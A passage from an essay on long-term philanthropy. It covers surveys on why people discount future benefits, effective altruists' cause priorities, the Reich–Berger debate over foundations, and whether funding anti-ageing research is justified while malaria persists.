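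Jacobs and Matthews couldn't assign trust at random, so trusting people may also have differed from less trusting people in other ways. In Finland, people had only a slight preference for policies that paid off quickly, and their trust in politicians made no difference to that preference.

Selfishness is another possible explanation, since people might not want to pay for benefits they won't live to see. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this on 2,405 people in the United Kingdom. Each made eight choices between two imaginary policies, which varied at random in cost, lives saved and how long the benefits would take to arrive. People over 55 were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy with benefits in 50 years than one with benefits within 10, and 32 points less likely to choose one with benefits in 100 years.

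Participants' weaker support for later benefits doesn't appear to come from selfishness, which should have made support drop sharply once the benefits came after their own deaths. Support instead kept falling with each further delay, and parents answered much like people without children. Participants also cared more about the number of lives than the timing, and much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 in their own lifetimes. Barnfield suspects that uncertainty explains the remaining preference for quick results, but the experiment didn't test this.

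*Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, a study of 5,801 people by Law, Amormino and colleagues, found that people's judgments about future generations had more to do with how they treat socially distant people than with how they treat delay. Someone who cares little about strangers today is apparently likely to care little about strangers in 2200. The study doesn't show that doubt about the future is unimportant, because it compared social distance with delay, and *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard survey measures of patience tend to mix up dislike of waiting with dislike of risk.

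Some people may be indifferent to the distant future because they see no way to help. In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked 5,095 Americans across six studies to choose between saving fewer lives now and possibly saving more lives in the future. As the future rescue became less certain, more people chose the present lives, especially when the future people were many generations away. The experiments suggested that feeling more certain makes people more concerned about future generations, rather than concern making them feel more certain.

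Both explanations therefore seem partly right, though the evidence for doubt is stronger when the question is about public policy. What a donor should conclude depends on what people doubt. A voter who expects Congress to spend a pension fund on something else has no similar reason to distrust a laboratory, so a private donor may be able to pay for work that this voter would refuse to fund through taxes. Doubt that a drug will work, or that anyone can predict what people will need in 2300, applies just as much to privately funded work.

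### How the public and effective altruists rank the long term

Many people think society should do more to prevent human extinction, but few give it the priority that longtermists do. In five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found that people wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but people thought it would have to be around 30 percent before prevention should be the highest priority. They ranked it as one of several important issues.

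The public's reluctance to prioritize preventing extinction seems to reflect its values more than doubt about the facts. Greaves and MacAskill's case for preventing pandemics starts from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction, far below ordinary Americans' own estimate of 5 percent. Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change people's minds. Surveys in Britain and the United States suggest this is because people want to prevent extinction but don't think it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to rebuild. A donor who does think so can expect the public to keep valuing this work less than the donor does.

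Effective altruists are still divided over longtermism, though they have heard the arguments for it many times. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. About 70 percent rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty as highly. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that at least half of respondents thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources or more.

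The survey also asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes.

| Group of causes | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term, helping humans | About 37% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Longtermist, including global catastrophes | About 35% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term, helping animals | About 24% | Somewhat higher | Somewhat lower |

The arguments may persuade people as they get more involved, or people who reject them may drift away. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. The average response to the statement that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good was neutral, because one large group agreed and another disagreed. A high rating for AI doesn't make someone a longtermist either, since a person who expects an AI disaster within ten years can worry about it purely for the sake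 of people alive today.

### What the surveys can't show about giving

People can tell a researcher that future generations matter without giving anything up, and they may say so because it sounds good. Most of these studies also asked about laws or imaginary rescues, not about the participants' own money. However, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) report that people with exceptionally high concern for future generations donate more to charities with long-term aims than other people do. About a fifth of Americans show concern this strong. But most people give such charities nothing, so those who give more than others may still give little, and the comparison doesn't show that the concern caused the gifts.

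Donations alone can't show how much people care about future generations either. Most American donations go to organisations that mainly help people now. Someone who cares about the people of 2400 but can't think of a charity that would help them might give to a food bank, just as someone who doesn't care about them might.

Average opinions may matter little, because a few rich people can decide how much a small field receives. For example, if the couple behind Coefficient Giving changed their minds about AI safety, the field could lose much of its budget even if public opinion stayed the same.

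### Reich's case for foundations

This influence troubles Rob Reich, the political theorist behind the discovery argument. In his 2018 book *Just Giving*, he starts from a suspicion of foundations because they turn private wealth into public influence, yet nobody elects the people who run them, they can last forever, and taxpayers subsidise them through tax deductions. Reich doesn't think a donor's generosity excuses this. He thinks people in a democracy should examine large gifts as they would any other use of power.

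Reich defends foundations because they don't face elections, so they can run a social experiment for twenty years and survive the failures. If the experiment works, he argues, the foundation should present the evidence to the public and ask a legislature to pay for the programme. Reich calls this an audition, in which voters, through their representatives, decide whether to adopt what the donor chose to test.

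The white line along the edge of American roads is a good example of a donor handing over a success to the state. In the early 1950s, highways had lines only down the middle, and drivers at night stayed dangerously close to them. Marketplace's *Philanthropy's edge* describes how the metallurgist John Dorr, prompted by his wife, persuaded officials in New York and Connecticut to test lines along the outside. The lines reduced accidents but were expensive to paint, so Dorr's foundation paid for more tests and campaigned until the lines became almost universal. The case is weak evidence for long-term funding, however, because road tests can show a fall in accidents fairly quickly.

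Reich also thinks the state should keep responsibility for what it takes over. When California cut funding for public libraries, some people suggested that philanthropists step in. Reich told Marketplace that this would be a step backward.

Reich asks for public approval only after an experiment. That would have let Katharine McCormick go ahead with her plan for a contraceptive pill, which many state legislatures would probably have turned down. But approval afterwards is harder to arrange for a new technology, because firms usually sell it without a vote. The pill spread mainly because women wanted it and doctors prescribed it. Regulators checked whether it was safe enough to sell, not whether McCormick should have had so much influence.

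Reich's argument also assumes that elections make governments short-sighted, but governments may be able to correct some of that short-sightedness themselves. Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay a fuel tax for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the work. If such arrangements let governments run long experiments, foundations would have less of a special role.

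### Berger's reply

Reich debated Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, on 9 July 2026 at an event held by Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from Coefficient Giving. The two had been arguing about this for about 15 years. Berger sees a billionaire's giving as much like anyone else's, because all donors are trying to make the world better according to their own judgment. He thinks Reich demands too much public justification for billionaires' giving and leaves too little room for individual freedom.

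Berger accepts that foundations can run long experiments, but he thinks this is only a small part of their value. They can also help those that markets and voters overlook, such as farm animals or the poor people a malaria vaccine protects. Coefficient Giving also campaigns for more housing, which would mainly benefit people who can't vote in a city's elections because they can't yet afford to live there.

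This is a stronger case for philanthropy than Reich's, but a weaker one for preferring long-term technology. People who haven't been born belong on Berger's list because they can't buy or vote for anything, but so does a child in Malawi who needs a bed net now. If a gift is justified because its recipients are overlooked, the donor has no reason to favour the project that takes longer.

Reich agreed that donors act on their moral convictions, but asked why that should entitle them to tax subsidies, permanent institutions and so little accountability. He described how Bill Gates watched a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and decided to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said he sometimes has ideas about schools while exercising too, but doesn't have the money to try them out on other people's children. The subsidy makes donors' choices more than a private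 matter, and Berger himself complained that the tax system heavily favours donors in the top bracket, while people who don't itemise their deductions get nothing.

They disagreed less about helping the poor abroad. Reich admitted that his theory doesn't easily apply abroad, because it's about what a democratic state owes its own citizens and there is no world state. He called humanitarian aid a worthy "Band-Aid" and said that lasting solutions need a capable government in the country itself. But he told donors who didn't know what to do with their money to give a substantial share to GiveDirectly.

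### Three hundred years of guesswork

Reich defended long-term giving, arguing that donors who insist on measurable results within a year keep foundations from doing what they do best. But he thought some effective altruists had gone too far in the other direction. He said that anyone planning for 300 years from now should admit that much of it is guesswork.

The Americans in the generations survey thought officials should consider people about 400 years ahead. They and Reich could both be right, since people can care about those living in 2326 without knowing what would help them. Asteroid tracking is one of the few projects where scientists can make useful predictions that far ahead. Reich's remark is a serious objection to many longtermist projects, but it hardly applies to research on a vaccine or a drug for ageing, which people might be using in 30 years.

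Even a 30-year project is hard to reconcile with Reich's own safeguard, because the public can't judge the result until the end. If the first malaria vaccine had been a bad idea, its funders could have gone on paying for much of its 34-year development before anyone could prove them wrong. Demanding quick results would solve this problem, but it would also rule out most long-term research.

Berger favors funding both kinds of work. Coefficient Giving pays for bed nets, whose effects GiveWell has checked using household health surveys, and also for long shots, of which perhaps 1 in 100 will produce most of the value. He warned that much of philanthropy gets so little feedback that donors can repeat the same mistake for years. Donors to long projects could reduce this risk by publishing at the start what they expect to see after five and ten years, so that outsiders could check those predictions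 before the final result.

### Living longer while others die of malaria

Bill Gates made the best-known objection to Silicon Valley's long-term giving in a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session. Asked about immortality research, he said it seemed "pretty egocentric" for rich people to fund it while malaria and tuberculosis still existed, as Dave Smith reported in *Bill Gates Took A Shot At Google's Immortality Company*. He admitted it would be nice to live longer.

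Gates's complaint was about whom the research would help, not about long-term technology in general. According to 5G Technology World, he said in the same session that inventors capture too little of the benefit they create, that governments should spend more on research, and that politicians often think short term. These views are close to premises 1 and 2. He has also spent heavily on a malaria vaccine that took decades to develop.

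Fight Aging!'s *Disappointing Comments on Longevity Science From Bill Gates* replied that ageing also kills the poor. Malaria killed about 650,000 people in 2012, while ageing killed over 40 million, of whom perhaps 30 million were poor by American standards, nearly fifty times the malaria toll. But if each child saved from malaria gains 60 years of life and each old person given an anti-ageing therapy gains five, preventing the malaria deaths could have added about 39 million years and treating the poor 150 million, only about four times as many. The comparison also assumes that the therapy exists and that everyone can get it, while bed nets are already on sale.

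The same post argues that every technology reaches the rich first and then becomes cheap. Drugs for heart disease once went mainly to wealthy patients and are now available in rural India. This is a good reply to the claim that a treatment for the rich will never help the poor, but the wait can be long. In Clancy's model, a new technology takes 54 years to reach the average person, and many of the people who need malaria treatment today would be dead by then.

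A therapy would be just as useful if its funder had selfish motives, so calling a donor egocentric is not evidence about whether the research would work. Motives can still affect which research gets money, because a rich donor who fears ageing has no similar reason to fear tuberculosis.

The journalist Felix Salmon makes a different criticism in an essay for WIRED. He thinks founders who build services for billions of people come to see humanity as a mass of data. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg's letter to his newborn daughter, which said that all lives have equal value, including those of the many more people in future generations. Salmon worries that this view makes concern for people suffering now look narrow-minded, and that founders prefer hypothetical people because such people are "easier to model than the real humans next door".

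The surveys give little reason to think that concern for the future generally reduces concern for the present, though Salmon may be right about some founders. Syropoulos and colleagues report that people who care unusually strongly about future generations also tend to care more about distant strangers alive today. Zuckerberg's principle doesn't require anyone to ignore the living either. If all lives count equally, a donor should help whoever they can help most, and that may well be a child with malaria.

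The urgency objection can also be a claim about justice, that the worst-off people should come first even when money could do more good elsewhere. Estimates of lives saved per dollar can't refute this claim, because total benefit isn't the only standard it uses. The claim counts against spending on people who will probably be richer than anyone alive today. But it doesn't always favour quick results, since a child born into extreme poverty in 2045 will be as badly off as one born into it now. A donor who accepts it could still fund decades of research on the bacterium that damages the hearts of people in poor countries, but would find it harder to justify funding a drug that only rich people could afford for the first fifty years.
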